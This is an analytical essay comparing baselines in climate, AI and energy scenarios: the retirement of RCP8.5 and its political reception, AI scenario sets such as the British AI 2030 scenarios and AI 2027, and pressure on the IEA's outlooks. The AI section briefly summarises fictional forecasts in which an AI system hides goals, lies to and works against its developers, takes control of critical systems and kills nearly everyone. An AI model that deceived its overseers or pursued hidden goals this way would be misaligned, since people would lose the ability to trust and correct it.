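The warming estimates hardly changed. In May, Hausfather and colleagues calculated 2.8°C for the placeholder version of Medium and about 3.3°C for High. Hausfather's September figures are 2.9 and 3.3°C. Newer data on volcanic eruptions added 0.03 to 0.05°C to the later estimates. A fifth less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels should lower warming by considerably more than the volcanic data raised it, so other inputs, such as land use, methane or air pollution, probably changed as well.

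### How much of the fall is progress

In the May calculation, Medium was about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues argue that part of that difference is due to cheaper clean energy and new policies, and that another part exists only because RCP8.5 was never a likely future. They estimate the size of each part.

They start from the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's sixth assessment, which average about 3.5°C. The Medium scenario reaches 2.8°C, and they attribute the 0.7°C difference to progress. The remaining 1.0°C is the gap between RCP8.5 and the average baseline, and no policy or invention was needed to close it. On this estimate, progress accounts for about 40% of the 1.7°C fall from RCP8.5 to Medium.

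The share due to progress depends heavily on the baseline. Around 2011, the median no-policy scenario led to about 4°C, and using that as the baseline would raise the share to 1.2°C, or 70%. With the final figure for Medium, the original calculation gives 0.6°C. Climate Action Tracker, a group that estimates the effect of current policies, lowered its projection for 2100 from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, but this 1.0°C fall measures changes since 2015, not the effect of climate policy as a whole. Hausfather and colleagues accept that nobody can know precisely where the world was heading.

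The revised SSPs mostly assume larger populations than the originals, so population doesn't explain the lower emissions. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before. Income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25% lower in most of the storylines, which would reduce emissions somewhat, but it is almost unchanged in SSP3, the storyline behind High.

The range of plausible scenarios also narrows as time passes. Van Vuuren compares the scenarios to a driver's estimates of arrival time. At the start, the driver has to allow for a traffic jam, but near the destination the driver knows whether there was one. Once emissions had stayed below RCP8.5 for some years, any new high scenario would start lower and have fewer decades to rise.

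But time alone did not lower the highest scenario in earlier sets. In the same simple model, the highest SRES scenario leads to 4.6°C of warming in 2100, RCP8.5 to 4.9°C and SSP5-8.5 to 4.6°C. Emissions were still growing quickly when researchers chose the first two. Growth had slowed by the time they chose SSP5-8.5, but they kept a pathway at 8.5 W/m² partly to allow comparison with older results.

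Chris Smith, a co-author of the April paper, gives more credit to progress. He told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but has since become so. Hausfather and colleagues doubt that the tripling of emissions in RCP8.5 was ever very plausible, but think a doubling was possible. The emissions record can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show what emissions would have been without that progress.

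### Whether the verdict covered SSP3-7.0

Pielke has written that the CMIP7 team declared RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 implausible. People who disagree with him about what the change means have also repeated the claim. In *They're Cheering the Wrong Scoreboard*, Gloninger criticises those celebrating the end of RCP8.5 but lists the same three scenarios as retired.

The April paper names only SSP5-8.5 in its sentence about implausible emissions and does not declare SSP3-7.0 implausible. When Van Vuuren and colleagues review earlier criticism of the extreme scenarios, they name SSP5-8.5, RCP8.5 and, at the low end, SSP1-1.9.

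Pielke's reading is a reasonable inference. If High marks the upper limit of plausible emissions, SSP3-7.0 should be implausible because it is higher. Its emissions from 2024 to 2100 total 5,140 billion tonnes, compared with 3,820 billion for High, and it leads to 3.7°C of warming instead of 3.3°C. Gloninger also points out that it assumes a population of nearly 13 billion in 2100, far more than current projections. However, the designers wrote that plausible emissions might lie outside their range, and SSP3-7.0 is much closer to the top of that range than SSP5-8.5 is.

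The High scenario assumes the kind of policy reversal that led Hausfather and Peters to call SSP3-7.0 "unlikely", but it still ends up lower than SSP3-7.0, so a rollback alone would not be enough to reach it. All three scenarios can fairly be called "retired", since the new set contains none of them, but the paper called only emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5 "implausible".

The distinction matters for studies that used SSP3-7.0 as a more moderate alternative to SSP5-8.5. Pielke thinks tens of thousands of studies based on the three scenarios need careful reconsideration. That may be right for studies that presented their results as the expected future, but those that used a strong forcing to make the climate's response easier to detect remain valid.

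### The political reception

American conservatives had objected to RCP8.5 well before the new set appeared. Project 2025, a policy programme that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, called on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". It listed this as a priority for the first day of a new administration.

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that names RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science under the previous administration. It describes the pathway as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as coal use beyond recoverable reserves. It adds, correctly, that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Even Pielke wrote that the order's description of RCP8.5 fell short of the gold standard, in *What is a “Worst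 Case” Climate Scenario?* (2025), an article that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also published.

The Department of Energy went further that year in a report meant to justify rescinding the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases in the United States. More than 85 scientists responded that the report treated high-end scenarios as failed predictions to make the risks look exaggerated. The EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, but said it no longer relied on the report.

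The April paper attracted little attention outside the field at first, and some early coverage named the wrong organisation. On 5 May, Carbon Pulse's *UN climate panel scraps extreme scenarios* (2026) repeated media reports that the IPCC was refocusing its work on mid-range pathways. Pielke, in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, described ScenarioMIP as the committee responsible for "official IPCC scenarios".

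On 16 May, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He said Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans and to fund "bogus research programs". The *New York Post* then reported that the IPCC had quietly adjusted its scenarios, and the *Daily Caller* attributed the change to IPCC researchers.

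The IPCC replied on 20 May that it had not produced the paper and does not own any of the scenarios it assesses. It declined to comment on the paper's findings because it will assess them in its next report. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on physical science, added that the CMIP7 set will be only one of many the report considers. Van Vuuren said ScenarioMIP had consulted the IPCC on the design but treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment.

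The confusion is understandable because the IPCC commissioned the scenarios itself until SRES, and its reports still rely heavily on the sets that ScenarioMIP designs. CMIP also belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, which McSweeney and colleagues describe as another UN body. Trump therefore had the wrong committee, but he was close to right about the United Nations' involvement.

The president also wrongly treated a scenario as a prediction. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that researchers who consider a bad outcome aren't wrong just because it never happens. Gavin Schmidt called the circulating account a bad-faith fantasy about a normal update. Both are right about the purpose of scenarios, but many researchers had themselves presented RCP8.5 as business as usual, which made the president's version easier to believe.

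The new scenarios don't support Trump's other conclusion from the update, that climate change is not a serious danger. Van Vuuren considers the loss of the low end "by far the most important news", because even the lowest scenario now overshoots 1.5°C. PBL, the Dutch government research institute where he works, warns in *New Global Climate Scenarios* that warming under High could exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds strongly. Van Vuuren adds that temperatures have recently risen faster than in the scenarios, for reasons researchers don't yet understand. The IPCC has also raised its estimates of the risks at any given level of warming, so a cooler scenario doesn't necessarily mean less damage than older studies projected.

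Hausfather and colleagues found it ironic that Trump attacked high-emission scenarios, because his administration is rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open. Those policies resemble the storyline of the High scenario.

FactCheck.org asked the White House whether Trump had meant the IPCC and whether he thought climate change was a serious problem. Spokeswoman Taylor Rogers answered that climate activists "continue to be 'Wrong! Wrong! Wrong!'" and that the president continued to be right.

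The paper also caused political trouble in the Netherlands, where members of the lower house of parliament asked the government in writing how RCP8.5 had become the only reference scenario and whether it had misled policymakers for years (Tweede Kamer, 2026). They asked why van Vuuren's institute had not issued a press release about the paper. These are better questions than those Trump's post raised, because they concern how people used the pathway and how openly researchers corrected the record.

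Trump raised the subject again on 23 November, just after international climate talks had failed, according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). He claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. No group had done so, as Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*. She thinks he was most likely distorting the same scenario update as in May.

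## Baselines and no-intervention assumptions in AI scenarios

Climate modellers dropped the no-policy baseline from their newest set of scenarios and now compare new measures with the Medium scenario, which keeps 2025 policies in place. Writers of AI scenarios also need a baseline, and they use at least four different ones, often without saying which they mean.

| Baseline | Assumption | What a comparison with it measures |
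|---|---|---|
| No AI | The economy grows as if AI did not exist | The total effect of AI |
| No new policy by one government | That government does nothing new, but others may act | What that government could change |
| Continued trends | Past rates of change persist | The effect of a break in the trend |
| Unhindered race | Developers and states compete and nobody agrees to slow down | The effect of slowing down |

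The baseline in the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues is an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year. This works well as a reference point, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a forecast because people already use AI.

Continued trends are more ambiguous, because the result depends on which trend the writer extends. The OECD's Progress Continues trajectory extends the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. In it, AI carries out month-long projects by 2030. An economist who extends past growth and employment instead gets a world much like the present one. Both scenarios continue past trends, but employment may not stay on its old path if AI does month-long projects cheaply.

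### Business as usual as the mildest case

The economist Anton Korinek used the economic trend as his baseline in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), which sets out three scenarios for economic policymakers. In the "traditional, business as usual" scenario, AI automates some cognitive work and displaced workers move into jobs that are on average more productive. In the other two, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can do all human work tasks, within 20 years or within five. Output then grows much faster, but wages collapse as the economy approaches AGI, because machines are no longer scarce and can replace labour.

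Business as usual is the mildest of Korinek's scenarios, while climate researchers gave the name to their most extreme pathway. This is because greenhouse gas emissions come from things people already do, so more of the same leads to more warming, whereas the disruption in Korinek's scenarios comes from a break with economic history. People who mistake the label for a forecast will therefore expect too much warming and prepare too little for AI.

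Korinek did not present the mild case as the most likely. He gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, which leaves up to 70% unassigned and the scenarios unranked. He also called the 20-year case the "baseline", so "baseline" and "business as usual" are different scenarios in the same article.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by April 2025, Korinek had dropped the word "baseline" but kept "business as usual", now described as a productivity boost like that of the internet boom. Other economists use the phrase similarly. In a note for the International Monetary Fund, Brollo (2024) advised governments to prepare for both "business as usual and highly disruptive scenarios".

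That usage may be disappearing. In December 2025 the IMF held a scenario exercise with Korinek's research initiative. The IMF's follow-up note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* (2026), recommends treating AI as more than a standard technology shock. The mildest scenario in the 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues is called "modest", which is a better name because it describes the size of the effect without implying that it is normal.

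### The British scenarios for 2030

The British government uses the second kind of baseline. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, contains five scenarios that leave out any UK government policy intervention, so that departments can test their own policies against them. It does not give likelihoods for the scenarios.

The set replaces one that the office drafted in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety and published in April 2025. For that first set, the office chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how safe it is, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. It removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13 of the 32, and experts voted for the final five. For the new set, the office separated job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them.

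| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slows | Slows | Continues | Continues | Accelerates |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

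The scores cover only outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that writes nearly all code and is well ahead of 2026 systems.

- In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and data slow progress after 2028. AI stocks fall, and job losses mostly affect junior staff.
- In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses benefit from cheap AI, and so do criminals. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems.
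- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of the tasks of a remote worker. People still supervise most of the work, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms.
- In Transformation Economy, AI has the same abilities, but two American companies dominate the market and firms replace workers on a large scale. Only half of those workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.
- In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical systems, and people dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China.

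The first two scenarios share a level of capability, and so do the next two. Each pair resembles a row of the climate scenario matrix, where the forcing stays the same and the society changes. But Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on all five other scores, so comparing them can't show whether, for instance, market concentration or weak cooperation does more harm.

It is also unclear how much policy the office left out. Other governments intervene heavily in these scenarios. In Take-Off, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain has apparently already joined these standards in the scenario, so British officials could not easily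 use it to test whether to join.

The guidance for users adds to the confusion. It suggests testing plans against the failure of policies that people expect to work, such as a system of checks agreed by government and leading AI laboratories. The baseline therefore seems to include some existing policy. A stated cut-off date, like the one for Medium, would make this clearer.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) called its five scenarios "policy off" and said it was implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. The team also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require policy. The fact that all five scenarios are troubled is therefore not evidence that trouble is likely. In 2026 the office added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

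Users have already begun to adapt the new set of scenarios. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants departments to treat it as "a shared baseline", meaning a common starting point. The health department treated high AI capability as "a baseline assumption" and used only the last three scenarios. It reasoned that the important question for health care is how Britain uses advanced AI, not whether it will exist. Those three scenarios are a demanding test of many policies. But a hospital plan that relies on savings from AI would most obviously fail if progress slowed, and the department left out both scenarios in which that happens.

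### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known account of the unhindered race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. It follows a single storyline up to autumn 2027. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI system that makes OpenBrain's research on better algorithms about 50 times faster, and the company's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

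In the race ending, the committee continues, and Agent-4's successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to pause and reassess. Outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They replace it with a more transparent system that speeds up research only 20-fold.

The race ending of "AI 2027" contains a lot of government policy, although it looks like a baseline for the slowdown ending because the two start from the same point and separate at one vote. By the time of that vote, American officials have tightened restrictions on chip exports, wiretapped OpenBrain's employees and planned how to seize other companies' data centres, and China has nationalised its AI research. The race ending leaves out only an agreement or decision to slow down.

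The slowdown ending also changes much more than the speed of research. The president effectively closes the AGI projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Researchers then find a training method that gives the AI the intended goals, which the writers consider technically optimistic. The committee's vote alone therefore can't explain the difference between extinction and survival. A third ending, in which the committee slows down but the research fails, would show how much survival depends on luck.

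Climate modellers build a baseline without asking whether it is likely, whereas the race ending of AI 2027 is both Kokotajlo and colleagues' baseline and their best guess. They wrote it first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and stated that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control, starting from the same point. They recommend neither ending, although they think the committee is right to slow down.

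AGI may be unlikely to arrive even in the year that a forecast rates most likely. According to a note added to "AI 2027" in November 2025, 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in the forecasts behind the scenario, while the median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, 2027 could have a 15% chance, more than any other year, and AGI could still be more likely to arrive after 2028 than before.

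Detail lowers the probability further. If a story depends on ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Detail also makes a story easier to imagine, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they can easily imagine. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, warns of this effect in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) and considers fixating on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. It advises policy writers to work out their default picture of the future, insert a proposed policy and see what changes. Modellers use baselines in the same way, and the method has the same weakness, since a policy may look useless only because the default picture leaves out the problem it would solve.

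### A scenario with the policies of December 2026

None of these four baselines is a current-policy scenario like Medium. Medium counts policies that governments are implementing, leaves out unbacked pledges, and extends policies past their end dates. Under these rules, a few AI laws would clearly count as of December 2026, but more cases would be doubtful.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Laws only | Voluntary commitments kept |
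|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties phased in | Include | Include |
| China's rules for generative AI services | In force since 2023 | Include | Include |
| China's promised further legislation | Announced | Leave out | Leave out |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Leave out | Include |
| Company safety frameworks | Written by the companies | Only what the law requires | Include |
| Anthropic's training delay | Due to end in January 2027 | Leave out | Include once |
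| AI employees' call for tools to slow development | Request | Leave out | Leave out |

Laws are the easiest part of a baseline to settle. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Under the climate rule, that statement belongs with the national pledges that the Medium scenario leaves out. The employees' letter is even further from being a policy. As quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

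The White House accord is harder to place in a baseline. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. A scenario frozen on 1 December would include the accord but not these deadlines. One frozen on 31 December would also include the auditors, if the companies met their deadline, but not the standards.

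Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when their models reach certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before staff may use it and another before release. A company can usually revise such rules whenever it likes. SB 53, a California law of 2025, legally required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they still chose much of its content and could change it if they published their reasons.

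Anthropic's training delay shows that the climate rules can fit AI policies badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Medium's designers would extend a policy past its end date. If a modeller applied this rule literally, Anthropic would never train the model. The modeller could instead assume a six-week delay before every new model, but nobody has announced such a policy. It seems most sensible to include the delay once and let it end. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

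**Voluntary commitments.** A modeller can hold a carbon tax fixed and calculate how a power company responds, because the company doesn't set the tax. But voluntary AI commitments come from the same companies whose behaviour the scenario is meant to project. Holding a commitment fixed means assuming that a company will keep it even if a rival pulls ahead, which writers of race scenarios doubt.

Leaving voluntary commitments out is not a neutral choice either. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog says that no existing US statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. If that is right for federal law, a scenario that includes only laws would have few direct limits on the most advanced American developers and would look much like the unhindered race. Publishing both versions is probably the best solution, because the gap between them would show how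 much depends on companies keeping their promises.

Even fixed rules can have changing effects, because many apply only above a threshold. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. As training runs grow, more models cross that threshold without any change in the law. Company frameworks also use thresholds, usually defined by dangerous capabilities. A modeller would therefore need to choose a capability trajectory before working out which policies applied.

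The modeller would also have to treat policies that speed AI up, such as government purchases of AI and support for data centres, as interventions, along with export controls that slow some countries more than others. A scenario that removed only the safety rules would still include government intervention.

The Medium climate scenario assumes that policies stay the same for 75 years. An AI scenario running to the end of 2030 would need to assume this for only four years, but if the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 100-fold in that time. Governments would probably change their policies as AI advanced that much, so even a four-year assumption of fixed policy is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast.

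### Where the baseline is already the forecast

Users of RCP8.5, a high-emission baseline, gradually came to treat it as an expected future, and its builders objected. Some writers on AI have treated their baseline as an expected future from the start. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios in July 2026 (*First look*) that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo". He was presenting the AI Futures Project's new scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention.

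The group calls the new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. That forecast fits the unhindered race, but governments might instead agree on something weaker than the plan, companies might slow down voluntarily, or progress might stall for technical reasons.

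Some readers make stronger claims about a scenario than its writers do. *Thoughts on AI 2027* is a post on the website of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI. It calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". This may be a fair criticism of the slowdown ending, but it doesn't make the race likely, because two endings cover only a small part of what could happen.

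Treating the race as the expected future is more defensible than treating RCP8.5 that way, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write a forecast and explained their reasoning. The British scenarios came with a disclaimer that they were not predictions, so a newspaper that reported Take-Off as what the government expects would repeat the mistake made with RCP8.5.

A forecast that also serves as a warning is hard to judge afterwards. Suppose forecasters predict that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if nobody intervenes. If governments act on the warning and superintelligence has not arrived by 2031, critics could still quote the 2030 date as a failed prediction, as Trump did with RCP8.5. To prevent this, forecasters could publish the date they expect if governments do nothing, the probability that governments will act, and the date they expect overall.

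## Political pressure on the International Energy Agency's scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has less freedom to choose and name a baseline than most writers of AI scenarios, because governments pay for its energy scenarios and oil companies, investors and campaigners use them. Climate campaigners have pressed the agency to build its main report around a scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. Republicans in the United States have pressed it to bring back a scenario that counts only policies already in force.

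### The agency and its Outlook

Large oil-importing countries, led by the United States, founded the IEA in 1974 to protect their supplies after the Arab oil embargo. Officials from the energy ministries of its 32 members sit on its Governing Board, which approves the budget and work programme by weighted vote. The board appoints the executive director by unanimous decision. Fatih Birol, formerly the agency's chief economist, has held the post since 2015.

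News reports put the American share of the agency's budget at either 14% or about a quarter, and both are roughly right. *Restoring the International Energy Agency's Energy Security Mission* (2024), a report by the Republican staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, says that since 2021 the United States has paid on average 23% of the regular budget, which comes mainly from members' dues, but 14% of the total, which includes voluntary contributions. The sums are small. Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024) reports that the United States contributed $5.8 million to the regular budget in 2023, plus voluntary payments averaging about $1 million a year.

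The agency's main publication is the *World Energy Outlook*, which has come out every year since 1998. Its scenarios start from the same data and assume the same population and economic growth, but differ in policies, goals and how quickly new technology spreads. None of them is a forecast, according to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

Many users treat the agency's scenarios as forecasts anyway. *Off Track* (Muttitt, 2018), a report for the campaign group Oil Change International, describes how governments and companies used the agency's main scenario to support coal mines in Australia, oil leasing off Arctic Alaska and tar sands projects in Canada. In 2024, by contrast, a senior Biden administration official used the agency's projections to defend a pause on new approvals for liquefied natural gas exports.

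### From Reference to Net Zero

| Scenario | Main assumption | Years in the Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Governments keep the policies they have adopted and add none | Until 2009 |
| Current Policies | The same, under a new name | 2010–2019, and since 2025 |
| New Policies | Governments also carry out announced plans, at least in part | 2010–2018 |
| Stated Policies | The same, under a new name | Since 2019 |
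| 450 | Carbon dioxide stays near 450 ppm, for a 50% chance of holding warming below 2°C | 2009–2016 |
| Sustainable Development | The world meets climate, energy access and air pollution goals together | From 2017; Net Zero later took its place |
| Announced Pledges | Governments meet all their climate pledges in full and on time | 2021–2024 |
| Net Zero | Energy emissions reach net zero by 2050, and warming is 1.5°C in 2100 | Since 2021 |

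The agency calls Current Policies and Stated Policies "exploratory" because modellers start from policies and project where they lead. Net Zero is "normative" because modellers start from a goal and work backwards to the steps it requires. The 2025 Outlook added another normative scenario, ACCESS, in which everyone has electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040.

Until 2010, the Outlook focused on what would happen if governments did nothing more. That year the IEA declared the old Reference Scenario "dead (though reborn as the Current Policies Scenario)" and made New Policies the central case. Nobuo Tanaka, then the executive director, said in the IEA's *Recent policy moves a start but much stronger action is needed* that the agency had taken governments "at their word", though cautiously.

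Stated Policies, the successor to New Policies, does not include every promise. The agency judges whether each plan can overcome limits such as weak power grids or a lack of finance, and it does not assume that countries will meet their pledges under the Paris Agreement.

Japan's fuel economy rules show how the two exploratory scenarios differ. The rules aim for new cars that use about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030, and both scenarios assume carmakers achieve this. Consumption then stays at 4 litres under Current Policies but falls to about 3 litres by 2050 under Stated Policies, because the agency assumes in the latter that Japan will keep tightening its rules.

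Current Policies also assumes slower progress in overcoming technical barriers, so the gap between the two scenarios doesn't measure the effect of policy alone. The same was true of the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

### The campaign for a 1.5°C scenario

According to Muttitt, the New Policies scenario took up about 80% of the Outlook's narrative and led to between 2.7 and 3.3°C of warming. The agency said publicly that the scenario was only a model's projection. But it also called New Policies "our main scenario" and said it described "where are we heading", which sounds much like a forecast. Muttitt wanted the agency to put its climate scenario at the centre and keep New Policies as a secondary case showing where governments had to do more.

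Muttitt also thought the climate scenario was too weak. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments tightened their goal from 2°C to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to reach 1.5°C. Yet the Sustainable Development Scenario, introduced two years later, followed the same emissions path as the 450 Scenario it replaced.

On 2 April 2019, 60 investors, academics, campaigners, and business and faith leaders sent Birol a letter with similar demands. Climate Home News' *Global energy agency asked to stop normalising dangerous climate change* lists the chief executive of the insurer Allianz and the climate scientist James Hansen among the signatories. The signatories asked the agency to rename New Policies and make clear that it was a "business as usual" scenario on a dangerous course. They also wanted the "central reference" to be a scenario with a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to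 excerpts in Carbon Tracker's *IEA*.

Birol (2019) replied in *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all* that the Sustainable Development Scenario was already "fully aligned" with the Paris Agreement and more ambitious than most comparable scenarios. He did not address the request to make it the central case.

In November 2019 the agency renamed its New Policies Scenario the Stated Policies Scenario. The IEA (2019) said it chose the new name to emphasize that the scenario considered only policies governments had already announced. Oil Change International welcomed the change in Common Dreams (2019), because the old name had suggested new ambition. The agency kept the same method, so the improvement required no new modelling.

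Campaigners still wanted a different central case. In a second letter that month, 64 signatories, including several Nordic pension providers, warned that the Outlook could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", as IPE, a pensions magazine, reported. Companies that expect demand for oil to grow will open new fields, and once they have spent the money, they have a strong reason to keep pumping even if demand is lower than expected. The argument is plausible, but if companies instead planned for the steep fall in a 1.5°C scenario and demand stayed high, oil and gas could run short. American Republicans later criticised the agency on these grounds.

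Another letter followed, and its signatories included an investor group whose members managed €30 trillion. The agency said it would bear the suggestions in mind, according to Hart Energy.

In 2021 the presidency of that year's UN climate conference asked the agency what limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean for energy, and the agency responded with its Net Zero scenario. The scenario required no new oil and gas fields beyond those companies had already committed to. Oil Change International, writing in Common Dreams (2021), called this conclusion "huge". Campaigners now had the scenario they wanted, but the agency's main account of where the world was heading was still its Stated Policies scenario.

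### The loss of Current Policies

The agency had dropped its Current Policies scenario in 2020. A year earlier, it had said in *World Energy Outlook 2019 highlights deep disparities in the global energy system* (IEA, 2019) that this scenario showed "the path the world is on right now". In 2020 it found it "difficult to imagine" the same pathway prevailing (Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA*). The pandemic had upset energy markets in between, but the change was still abrupt.

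The agency's description of its Stated Policies scenario (STEPS) also changed. The 2020 Outlook warned readers against taking it as a baseline, but in 2024 Laura Cozzi, one of the agency's directors, said that "STEPS for us is the baseline". The Republican staff of the Senate committee quoted both statements, which do contradict each other.

Republicans took up the issue after the Biden administration paused gas export approvals. On 21 March 2024, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Birol that the agency was discouraging investment in energy supplies, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *International Energy Agency has Abandoned its Energy Security Mission* (2024). Axios' *IEA takes heat as GOP alleges shift from energy security* (2024) reported that they also asked why the agency had dropped its Current Policies scenario,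 which they considered a more neutral reference case.

Birol answered on 5 April that the Current Policies scenario "was not a policy-neutral approach", because it left out actions that governments had said they would take. He also defended the agency's projection that fossil fuel demand would peak before 2030 under stated policies. Barrasso told Axios that politicians' promises were no substitute for laws.

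In December 2024 Barrasso's staff argued more fully for a reference case without planned policies, because including a policy in the baseline hides its costs and benefits. For example, if a planned rule would cut oil use by two million barrels a day and the baseline already includes it, comparing that baseline with a scenario that also includes the rule shows no effect. This is a good argument for publishing a current-policy scenario, and climate modellers now use their Medium scenario in much the same way.

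The staff were less convincing when they called such a scenario neutral, because, like Medium, it assumes that governments stop changing their policies. That assumption is useful to a government testing a new rule, but a company deciding whether to build a gas terminal needs an estimate of actual demand, and one central case can't serve both well.

### The return of Current Policies

In February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the agency said that it was considering bringing back its Current Policies scenario for the next Outlook, according to EnergyNow (2025). The new energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the agency's projections of a peak in oil demand "nonsensical", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. After the agency confirmed that the scenario would return, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2025) welcomed the "course correction" in a letter to Birol on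 7 November, five days before the Outlook came out.

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Oil demand | 105 million barrels a day in 2035 and 113 million in 2050, up from 100 million in 2024 | Peaks around 2030 |
| Gas demand | Rises 31% by 2050, to 5,600 billion cubic metres | Rises until 2035 |
| Coal demand | A fifth lower by 2050 | At or near its peak, then declines |
| Warming in 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

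The oil figures come from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), and the gas volume from the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*. The oil exporters' group OPEC expected even more growth, to 123 million barrels a day by mid-century. Growth on the scale of the Current Policies scenario requires some pessimistic assumptions about technology, such as electric vehicles never rising above their present low share of sales in the United States or India. Even so, renewables become the world's largest energy source before 2050 in that scenario.

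The agency put the Current Policies scenario first in the report's chapters and data tables, although Evans and Nam counted slightly more mentions of Stated Policies. The agency did not rank either scenario as more likely. It left out the Announced Pledges scenario because, it said, many countries had not yet submitted their new climate targets.

In an interview carried by BusinessDay, Birol denied that American pressure had revived the scenario and pointed to growing political and economic uncertainty. The agency also said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. Evans and Nam attribute the revival to pressure from Washington, as does the shareholder campaign group Follow This in *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025).

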